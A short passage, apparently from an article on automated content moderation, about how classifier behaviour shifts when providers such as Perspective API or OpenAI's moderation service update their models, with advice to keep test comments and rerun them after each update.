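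Any of these repairs can stop working when the provider updates the model. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which a later version of Perspective API labelled 49 per cent fewer prompts as toxic in the same widely used test set. They warn that the model behind OpenAI's moderation service can also change while its name stays the same, and that the people who write policy prompts keep no better track of versions. A platform that has tuned its policy around "gay" or "idiot" should save its test comments and rerun them after every update to the model or the prompt.
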